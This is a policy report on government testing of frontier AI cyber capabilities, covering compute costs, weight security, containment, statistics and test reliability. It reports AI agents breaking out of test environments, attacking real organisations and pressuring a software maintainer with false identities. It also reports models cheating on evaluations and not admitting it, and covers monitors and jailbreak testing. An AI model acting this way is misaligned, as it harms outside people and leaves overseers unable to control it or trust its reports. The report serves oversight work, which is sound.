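UK AISI estimated the longest cyber tasks that models can complete four times out of five, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly two hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60 per cent faster. A minister who saw only the results from the smaller budget would underestimate both the present danger and how quickly it was growing.

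A low cap on tokens stops the longest tasks first. In the institute's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. If that pattern holds, a test capped at 100 million tokens cannot show whether a model could carry out an attack that would take a person a week.

The benefit of larger computing budgets varies by subject. McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity and compared scores at larger budgets with scores at the budgets published evaluations typically use. The average gain was about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, though the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gain was 1.3 points or less on two software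 tests that already had large budgets, and negligible on a medical test. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, low budgets are a bigger problem for cyber tests than for written biology questions.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that newer models made good use of computing budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, both in AISI's own tests and in private tests by the security company Irregular. Irregular's results help because an institute that wants more money for computing has an interest in this finding. In the cyber tests, the models received automatic confirmation when they succeeded, which is reasonable because a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

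### What a long test costs

If an institute tested a model on 20 long cyber tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, the test would use up to 20 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost up to $100,000.

20 tasks × 10 attempts × 100 million tokens = 20 billion tokens

20,000 million tokens × $5 per million = $100,000

Each attempt costs $500. With a budget of 1 billion tokens per attempt, the same test costs $1 million.

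The price per token is the weakest assumption. UK AISI has published much lower costs for a 100-million-token range run with several models. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley discusses an estimate of $12,500 per attempt for Mythos Preview. He calls this a ceiling because it prices every token at the output rate, which is five times the input rate.

| Price used | One attempt, 100 million tokens | 200 attempts | 200 attempts with ten times the tokens |
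|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per million tokens | $500 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $17,000 | $170,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $9,200 | $92,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $238 | $2,380 |
| Mythos Preview, ceiling | $12,500 | $2.5 million | $25 million |

At $5 per million tokens, testing eight releases a year would cost $800,000. Testing each model with and without its safeguards would double that to $1.6 million, more than CAISI would have left after paying the team of 34. The tenfold token budget would bring the cost to $16 million. UK AISI could afford that, but it would take nearly a fifth of its annual funding.

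### Testing with less money than an attacker

An attacker with the same $100,000 can spend it all on one target. That buys 20 billion tokens, 200 times what the institute allowed in any single attempt. The attacker needs only one success, but the institute wants to know how often the model succeeds, so it has to divide its money among many tasks and repeated attempts. A government can therefore spend as much as an attacker and still miss what the attacker would find.

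Spending more on a test does not always improve a model's results. UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each gain cost about twice as much as the one before. On The Last Ones, the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving well before its tokens ran out. A poorer government needs to know whether a model has stopped improving or has only run out of budget.

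The institute can check whether a model would score higher with more computing by recording its success rate at several points, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens. If the rate is still rising at the last point, the report should call the score a lower bound and state how much an attempt cost. The institute can then give a much larger budget to the two or three tasks that would matter most in a real attack. It should be careful about replacing one long attempt with many short ones, since McFadyen and colleagues found that this worked least well on tasks where each step builds on earlier ones.

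Testers can also save money by ending an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool for this. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, the method cut 57 to 97 per cent of the planned trials from a typical evaluation with 200 items and ten repeats. The savings may be smaller in a test of 20 dangerous tasks, because the method is designed to be more cautious when successes are rare.

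Tests that use less computing may not measure what a government needs to know. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites research that cut the computing for a large public benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. That is good enough for a customer choosing between products, but a government needs to know whether a model can break into a network, which it can't learn from a ranking.

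### Who pays when access is free

An institute can buy tokens like any other customer once a model is on sale, but before release only the developer can supply access. If the developer gives free access, it runs the test on chips that it could have used for customers or research. The institute still pays for its staff, its test material and the machines that run its cyber ranges.

Free access makes sense for a small institute and probably costs the developer much less than the list price, but it gives the developer some control over what the institute can find. If the success rate is still rising at 100 million tokens, a tester who wants to continue would have to ask the developer for up to $900,000 more in computing, at list price, to produce a result that might delay the developer's product. The developer could refuse for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips before a launch, or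 the tester might decide not to ask.

The agreement between the developer and the government's testing institute should set a token allowance in advance, large enough for the longest planned tests, and let the institute divide it among tasks without the developer's approval. The institute should set aside its own money to repeat part of the test after release, when it can buy access at the public price. Its report should disclose who paid and whether the allowance ran out. The test is still useful if the government cannot afford any of the computing, but the government should not describe the result as fully independent.

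### Computing for models that imitate an adversary's

All these figures cover the use of an existing model. Building one that imitates an adversary's model requires training, and the cost depends on the amount of training. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, retraining an open-weight model on 64 chips for a week would cost about $21,500. A month on 1,000 chips would cost $1.4 million. Training a new model on 50,000 chips for three months would cost $216 million, more than 2,000 times the cost of the $100,000 test.

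Even a national supercomputer falls far short of that last figure. Britain's most powerful AI machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 superchips, each combining a general processor with an AI chip, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Using the whole machine for a month would cost about $7.8 million at the same rate, and other researchers need it too.

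Smaller models can still answer some of the questions. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes how Geodesic Research and UK AISI trained language models from scratch to test whether stories about deceptive AI affect how a model behaves. Training from scratch let the team control all of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

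Governments should budget for training projects separately from release tests. A release test needs computing at short notice and for only a few weeks, while a training project can wait for its turn on a shared machine. If both draw on the same fund, one large training run could leave the institute without the money to test the next model.

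## Protecting the models and containing the tests

A government that tests a dangerous model must keep outsiders from stealing the model, the test questions or the findings, and must keep the model from acting on real systems during a test. A site can succeed at one of these and fail at the other. In July 2026, agents under test at Britain's AISI left the institute's own systems alone but tried to deceive and attack strangers on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

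### What a thief could take from an institute

An institute that tests a model through an API doesn't hold the weights, but it does hold login credentials for a version with few safeguards, its own private test questions, transcripts that may contain dangerous instructions, and notes on weaknesses the developer hasn't yet fixed. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data and results, and every other risk to that material as medium or lower. On those ratings, an institute should worry about accidental leaks at least as much as espionage.

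Attackers can do damage with stolen credentials at any access level. Hurel and colleagues describe a case in which attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. Like that chatbot, a testing institute is a trusted outsider with access. Hardware security keys, logins that expire when the test ends and alerts for unusual use would reduce this risk at little cost.

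With AL3 access, an institute may also receive internal reports on how a developer trains its models. RAND considers this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it is spread across an organisation rather than stored in one file. The simplest precaution is for the institute to decline documents it doesn't need for the test.

### Where a test can run

In a cyber test, the model may run on the developer's servers while its commands run in a cyber range on the institute's machines. The developer then has to protect the weights, and the institute has to contain the agent. The table compares places to keep the weights.

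| Location of the weights | Who can see what | Cost to the government | Tests it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer may see every question and answer; testers see what the developer shows them | Lowest: staff, test machines and perhaps tokens | Classified questions; anything the developer does not permit |
| Government's own machines | Testers can see everything; the developer sees only what they share | Chips, engineers and protection for the weights | Tests of closed models whose developers keep the weights |
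| Classified facility | Only cleared people see the questions, answers and findings | Highest: a special building, separate chips and cleared staff | Work by uncleared specialists; tests that need the live internet |
| Jointly controlled enclave | Each side hides its secrets from the other; both can see the agreed results | Special hardware, legal work and review of all test code | Improvised tests; transcript reading, if only scores may leave |

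Chips are a modest part of the cost of running a model on the government's own machines. If a frontier model needed 64 chips, running it for four weeks would cost about $86,000 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Guarding the weights against a foreign intelligence service would cost far more, and developers seldom hand them over. Government machines are therefore most useful for testing open-weight models, where only the questions and findings are secret.

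Most tests can stay on the developer's servers if the contract protects the test questions. A classified facility is worth its cost only for the few questions that draw on intelligence about attackers.

### Security levels 4 and 5

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Its five security levels match defences to these attackers. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by a leading cyber power, and Level 5 should stop most of its top-priority operations.

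*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what level 5 might require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, and who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, in buildings that follow the American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Inside the network, the model weights sit in separate enclaves that run only approved software.

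A physical limit on how fast data leaves an enclave protects the weights even if every other defence fails. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the line out carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. A thief would need almost four months to copy them. At four bytes a token, all the text from the 20-billion-token cyber test in the previous section would take about nine days to send over the same line. Testers who only need text can therefore work under a limit that makes theft very slow.

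RAND's researchers doubt that companies can do all this alone. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, applies the same levels to knowledge about training. They write that the top two levels could require isolated sites, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. The 2024 report's researchers contributed to a more ambitious proposal, published by the Washington think tank IFP, for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

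Companies need government help with some problems that money alone would not solve, and vetting is the clearest example. A company can interview an applicant and the applicant's referees, but it cannot search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough, and suggest classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers as possible remedies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that, for level 5 and the upper end of level 4, companies may also need to learn from intelligence agencies how states attack.

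Level 5 could also make outside testing harder. The network would have no outside connections, so testers would have to work on site. The draft also requires staff to screen incoming data for attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and safeguard tests contain such attempts. A government that helps a company reach level 5 should make sure the plans give its testers a room, a way to get security clearance and an exemption from data screening.

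An institute should protect what a developer lends it about as well as the developer does, which is much easier if the institute never holds the model's weights. It does not need level 5 security for everything. Even level 5 defences against theft would not be enough to contain the tests. The draft includes no measures specific to misaligned models, although many of the same defences should help, according to the draft.

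### Testing without seeing the other side's secrets

Developers want to keep their models private, and governments want the same for their test questions. On 27 March 2026, CAISI announced an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this kind of problem. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two organizations will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential.

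The work will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, as ExecutiveGov explains. Typically, the owner keeps the real data on its own server and gives researchers a fake sample with the same layout. The researchers use the sample to write their analysis code, then submit it. The owner checks the code, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. An AI developer could use this method to let an institute count how often virology appears in the developer's training data without handing it over.

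This protects the owner of the data but not a researcher whose code contains secret questions. To hide both, the parties can use a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. A test of 100 virology questions would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a program that will ask the questions, mark the answers and release the score.
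2. The enclave produces cryptographic proof that it is running that exact program.
3. The developer sends the weights and the institute sends the questions, both encrypted. Each side releases its key only after checking the proof.
4. The model answers inside the enclave, and the program releases the score.

The institute learns that the model solved ten problems, and the developer never sees the questions. But the institute would need the transcripts to explain such a low score, and the program could encrypt them so that only the institute can read them. The developer would then have to trust that the approved program cannot send out anything else.

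The hardware also has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that vendors do not claim their commercial designs resist physical attack. Whoever owns the building therefore has an advantage, which is a reason to put the machine under joint guard.

In its announcement, NIST promises research and gives workforce and productivity measurements as examples. These methods would work well for a fixed set of biology questions. A long cyber test would be much harder because the agent has to use tools and testers need to watch what it does.

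### The tests that reached real systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed within about two weeks of each other that models had acted against real organisations or people during tests. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic mistakenly believed its environment was closed. UK AISI had deliberately opened an outside connection. CyberScoop reported that another organisation disclosed unsanctioned actions at about the same time as UK AISI.

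AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The counts are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

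In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring the test itself might have caught the behaviour up to three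 days earlier.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The runs took place in an environment operated by the security company Irregular. The prompt told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The models therefore took real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. In the most serious incident, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

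The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read a random 1 per cent of the transcripts would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. A test site has to monitor every run by machine, even if people read only a few.

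In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' willingness to do harm for a narrow goal and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The August explanation is more convincing than the July one, because the oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The newest stopped when it reached the same conclusion, which is encouraging, but three incidents cannot establish a trend, and testers cannot rely on a model to stop itself.

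### What the testers changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, which its cyber tests previously allowed by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. It also began auditing past tests and asked METR for an outside review.

Anthropic briefly paused its own cyber tests and moved the riskiest ones into stronger isolation. It built a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added tests for such attempts to its pre-release checks, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

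Anthropic now requires outside cyber testers to accept similar rules if they use versions of its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before every evaluation, the testers must confirm that the environment is closed and check that the model cannot find a way out. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the testers work out whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong.

These rules are sensible, but they also affect government institutes and give the developer a say in how realistic an official test can be. An access agreement should require the developer to give written reasons if it objects to a test design. The institute should remain free to report what it could not test.

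### A checklist for a government test site

1. Before each series of runs, someone outside the team that built the test tries to reach the internet from inside it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that their connection was open, so a signed configuration form is not enough.
2. Staff solve the task by the intended route. The prompt then orders the model to stay within named systems and permitted actions. "You should not access the internet" is a better instruction than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
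3. An automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, commands and network traffic throughout the run. It can block an action before it takes effect.
4. A named person on duty can stop any run without asking the project leader or the developer. If the monitor fails, the run stops by itself.
5. The site tells affected parties within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and keeps the records they will need to repair the damage. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified the three organisations on the following Monday.
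6. A written agreement settles who pays if a test harms somebody outside it, and the government has money set aside for this.

The last item needs the most legal work. Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. These can settle claims between a developer and a tester, but the owner of a hacked computer has not agreed to them. The government should promise to compensate such victims first, then recover the money from whichever contractor was at fault. Otherwise a small company could wait years for payment while an institute, a developer and a supplier argue about who left a connection open.

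A public institute has a further reason to report quickly. If its AI agent breaks into a computer in another country, that country's government may suspect an intelligence operation. The institute should therefore arrange in advance for its national cyber agency to warn its foreign counterparts.

### Realism against containment

Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation and download tools, and they change their plans when they find something unexpected. A model in a sealed network can do much less of this, so its score may understate how much it could help a criminal. For this reason, AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Realistic tests are more informative for more capable models, but accidents are also more dangerous.

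An institute can recover much of the realism of the live internet by copying software libraries and documentation into the test network and adding imitation websites and services. An agent can then download a tool without reaching a stranger's computer, though setting this up takes staff time and the copies go out of date. If a task still needs something from outside, the institute can allow connections only to a short list of addresses.

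The institute should also measure how much containment lowers a model's test results. It could run 20 tasks in a bare sealed network and again with the copied material. If the success rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the results from the bare network greatly understated the model's ability. If the rate barely changes, the institute has less reason to ask for a live connection.

Tests of a model's behaviour need a different design. Clear instructions to stay within limits make an accident less likely, but they also prevent testers from seeing what the model would do without those instructions. Anthropic avoided this problem by having another language model simulate the results of every command, so the model being tested could attack an imaginary company without reaching any real systems. But the tested model may notice that its environment is simulated.

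Most release tests should by default run on a closed network with good copies of outside systems. Someone outside the testing team should have to approve any live connection, and only to answer a specific question that the closed network could not. A test with an approved connection still needs monitoring and a way to stop the run, because OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be closed.

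## Running the tests and judging whether the results can be trusted

Once an institute has a model, a team and a secure site, it usually has a few weeks to run the evaluation and decide how much to trust the results. UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026 are a good example because the institute published its scores along with many of the reasons to be careful with them.

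### From notice to finding

The testing team should start work before the model arrives by choosing a specific question about a threat. For example, it could ask whether someone with little hacking experience could use the model to take over a small company's network, and then choose tests that bear on that question. Asking how good the model is at hacking would be too vague, because no test result could settle it.

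The team then writes down what it will conclude from each possible result. If it waited for the scores, it could easily choose a threshold that gave a convenient answer. It might decide that one full takeover in ten attempts is enough to warn ministers, and that it will call the ability reliable only if the lower end of the statistical interval is above 50 per cent. The team can also write down a forecast and later check it against the results. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two had done so by December, so the institute knows that it underestimated the pace of progress.

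Once the connection works, testers first run an older model whose scores they already know. If its scores have changed much, something is wrong with the set-up. They then screen the new model with short automated tests to see where it has improved. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A result like that justifies spending most of the remaining time on longer attacks.

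Full elicitation usually takes the longest. Engineers try different tools and instructions on a version of the model without safeguards, and give it enough computing power to finish the tasks. They should tune this set-up on practice tasks and keep the scored tasks separate. Otherwise, the set-up may work only on the tasks they used to tune it.

Specialists also need to work with the model directly. A virologist who asks it how to fix a failed experiment may notice that its confident advice would make the next attempt fail too. Uplift studies usually take too long for a release test, so the institute will often have to rely on a few such sessions.

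Meanwhile, another group attacks the safeguards of the version customers will get. UK AISI measures the strength of these safeguards partly by how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but the testers still found some way round every system. Safeguards that take several hours of skilled work to break may deter an amateur, but they would hardly stop a state.

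Testers in a hurry can also dismiss a real weakness. In 2025, CAISI's experts found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that they first thought were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Staff then review the transcripts to find out how the model got its results, and the developer reads a draft of the report. The developer's engineers can catch mistakes, such as a filter left on by accident, but they may also dislike the conclusions, so the institute should record every change it makes in response to their comments.

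In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR said that they were supposed to check only for confidential material and that it had not changed its conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

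Finally, the team states how confident it is. A rating such as "moderate confidence" means little to a minister unless the team also names its weakest piece of evidence and the result that would change its mind.

### When days run short

The table compares two illustrative plans, one for 20 working days of access and one for five. Both show the stages in sequence, although a real team would overlap several of them.

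| Stage | 20-day plan | 5-day plan | What the shorter plan puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up check and screening | 2 days | 1 day | Little, if the tests are ready |
| Elicitation | 5 days | 1 day | Whether the score is close to the model's full ability |
| Long runs | 4 days | 1.5 days | How often the model succeeds |
| Expert trials | 3 days | None | Whether the answers would help a real person |
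| Safeguard testing | 2 days | Half a day | How long a patient attacker would need |
| Transcript review | 2 days | Half a day | Whether the scores are genuine |
| Developer's comments and final report | 2 days | Half a day | Whether factual errors remain |

Adding machines lets testers do more runs at once, but it doesn't shorten a long run. On UK AISI's hardest range, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to succeed. The short plan allows 1.5 days (36 hours), so testers would stop a typical successful run before it finished and record it as a failure.

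UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the faster GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The four days were enough for 12 runs but would have left little time to repair a fault in the range and start again.

An institute with only five days would do better to test one threat properly than three badly. It should also keep time for transcript review, which is tempting to cut because the scores are already available by then. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that pressure to move quickly may make it hard to do the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

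### Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated network

The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step range, starts with reconnaissance of the network and ends with control of all of it. The 20-hour completion time for a human expert is an estimate, and the institute has few timed human attempts even at the 8-to-12-hour tasks that are the longest in its narrow suite.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

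The newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April version had failed it, but only after getting stuck in the office network and never reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure showed almost nothing about whether it could attack such equipment. A government that read only the April score might have wrongly concluded that its power stations were safe from the model.

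The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that led defenders to stop the attack. The chance of completing all 32 without being stopped would be 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19 per cent. A model that finished 60 per cent of its attempts on the undefended range would then finish about 12 per cent on a defended one. A better model might learn to set off fewer alarms, so the calculation cannot replace a test with defenders.

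UK AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has endpoint protection (software that watches each computer for signs of attack) and no deliberately planted route to the target. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the developer's cyber safeguards were off.

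This answers only part of the question that the Mythos tests left open. Zero Energy still had no security team responding to alerts, and some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. A faulty router setting also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This probably made the task easier, though it cannot fully explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Still, the result is better evidence about attackers already inside a network than about those who have to break in.

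### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten do not mean that the true success rate is 30 per cent. The model might succeed half the time and have been unlucky. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, and the method that produces it captures the true rate in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval works reasonably well with few attempts. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96:

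centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the margin 0.248, which gives an interval of about 11 to 60 per cent. With 6 in 10, the interval is about 31 to 83 per cent.

The two intervals overlap widely. If both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The scores on The Last Ones therefore do not prove that the newer checkpoint was better, although its success on Cooling Tower makes that more likely. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the testers would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of confirming the difference.

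Under the example thresholds above, Mythos Preview would have triggered a warning to ministers in April. Neither version would have counted as reliable, because even the May interval has a lower bound of 31 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra would have counted as reliable on Zero Energy, where it succeeded in all 12 attempts, which gives an interval of about 76 to 100 per cent.

A score of zero needs the most care, because it is the one most likely to reassure people. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete The Last Ones in ten attempts. If its true success rate were p, the chance of ten failures in a row would be (1 − p) to the power of 10. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent. So a model that would succeed one time in four could quite easily fail all ten attempts. (The upper end of the Wilson interval is similar, at 28 per cent.)

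| Attempts without a success | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even a 5 per cent success rate offers little reassurance if attempts are easy to repeat. An attacker who could try 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders might notice the failed attempts, but they might miss them on a badly monitored network.

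These intervals don't account for differences between networks. Ten attempts on The Last Ones test a model on only one network, and another 90 would not show how it would perform against a company whose network is laid out differently. Once an institute has a rough success rate on one range, it may learn more from a second range than from further attempts on the first.

### Weak elicitation

Statistics cannot correct a test that failed to bring out the model's ability. The clearest warning is usually a score still rising when the computing budget runs out, as it was for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Another is that the developer's own testers got a higher score. Transcripts may also show the model failing for trivial reasons, such as a missing tool or a badly worded instruction.

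AISI's narrow cyber tests cap how much computing a model can use. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under this cap, but solved that task on every attempt without the cap. The cap is useful for measuring a trend, but a release decision should not depend on a capped score.

Testing a helpful-only version of the model lets the institute rule out refusals as the cause of low scores, and the developer's full test reports give it results to compare with its own. It also helps to know how the developer runs the model as an agent. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex coding software for this purpose, which probably saved METR days of trial and error.

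If weak elicitation were the only problem, an institute could treat every score as a lower bound. But scores can also be too high.

### Cheating

A model cheats when it breaks the rules or uses a shortcut that the task does not allow. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR tried to measure its time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

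The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three ways to score an attempt in which the model cheated is clearly right. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

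It nevertheless concluded, from other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures, and this reasoning would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend.

Cheating is common in cyber tests too. UK AISI examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, so testers cannot assume that the next model will cheat either more or less often.

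In one case, a set-up error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The attempt broke the rules of the test, but it was also evidence of the hacking ability the test was supposed to measure. A threat assessor should therefore report cheating separately and not simply score it as zero.

Asking a model whether it cheated on a test does not work well. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not always admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. A complete log of a model's actions is therefore more useful than its explanations.

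UK AISI uses another model to search the logs for cheating, and people review transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It believes no undetected cheating inflated its published results, but it cannot prove this. Missing even one cheat can distort the result of a small sample. If a model succeeded in three of ten attempts but cheated in one of those three, its score should be two out of ten.

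Access to the raw chain of thought still helps, because it sometimes shows that a model reasoned about whether an action was cheating before taking it. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it did not have full access to their chains of thought.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in normal use, and models can easily pick up the signs. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent it had placed in an isolated environment worked out which organisation was running the test, who one of the operators probably was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place, even though the institute had taken steps to prevent this. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

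A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, but it may also behave worse. Anthropic's models attacked real companies in tests partly because they thought the companies were part of the exercise, and a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Testers therefore cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that it will always behave worse in real use.

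Testers can give the model two versions of the same task. One might use invented company names and obviously artificial files, and the other realistic names, old emails and some clutter. If the model breaks the rules in 2 of 50 runs of the first and 15 of 50 runs of the second, an average across all 100 runs would hide that difference, which is the most important result. Equal rates would be more reassuring, though the model might have recognised both as tests.

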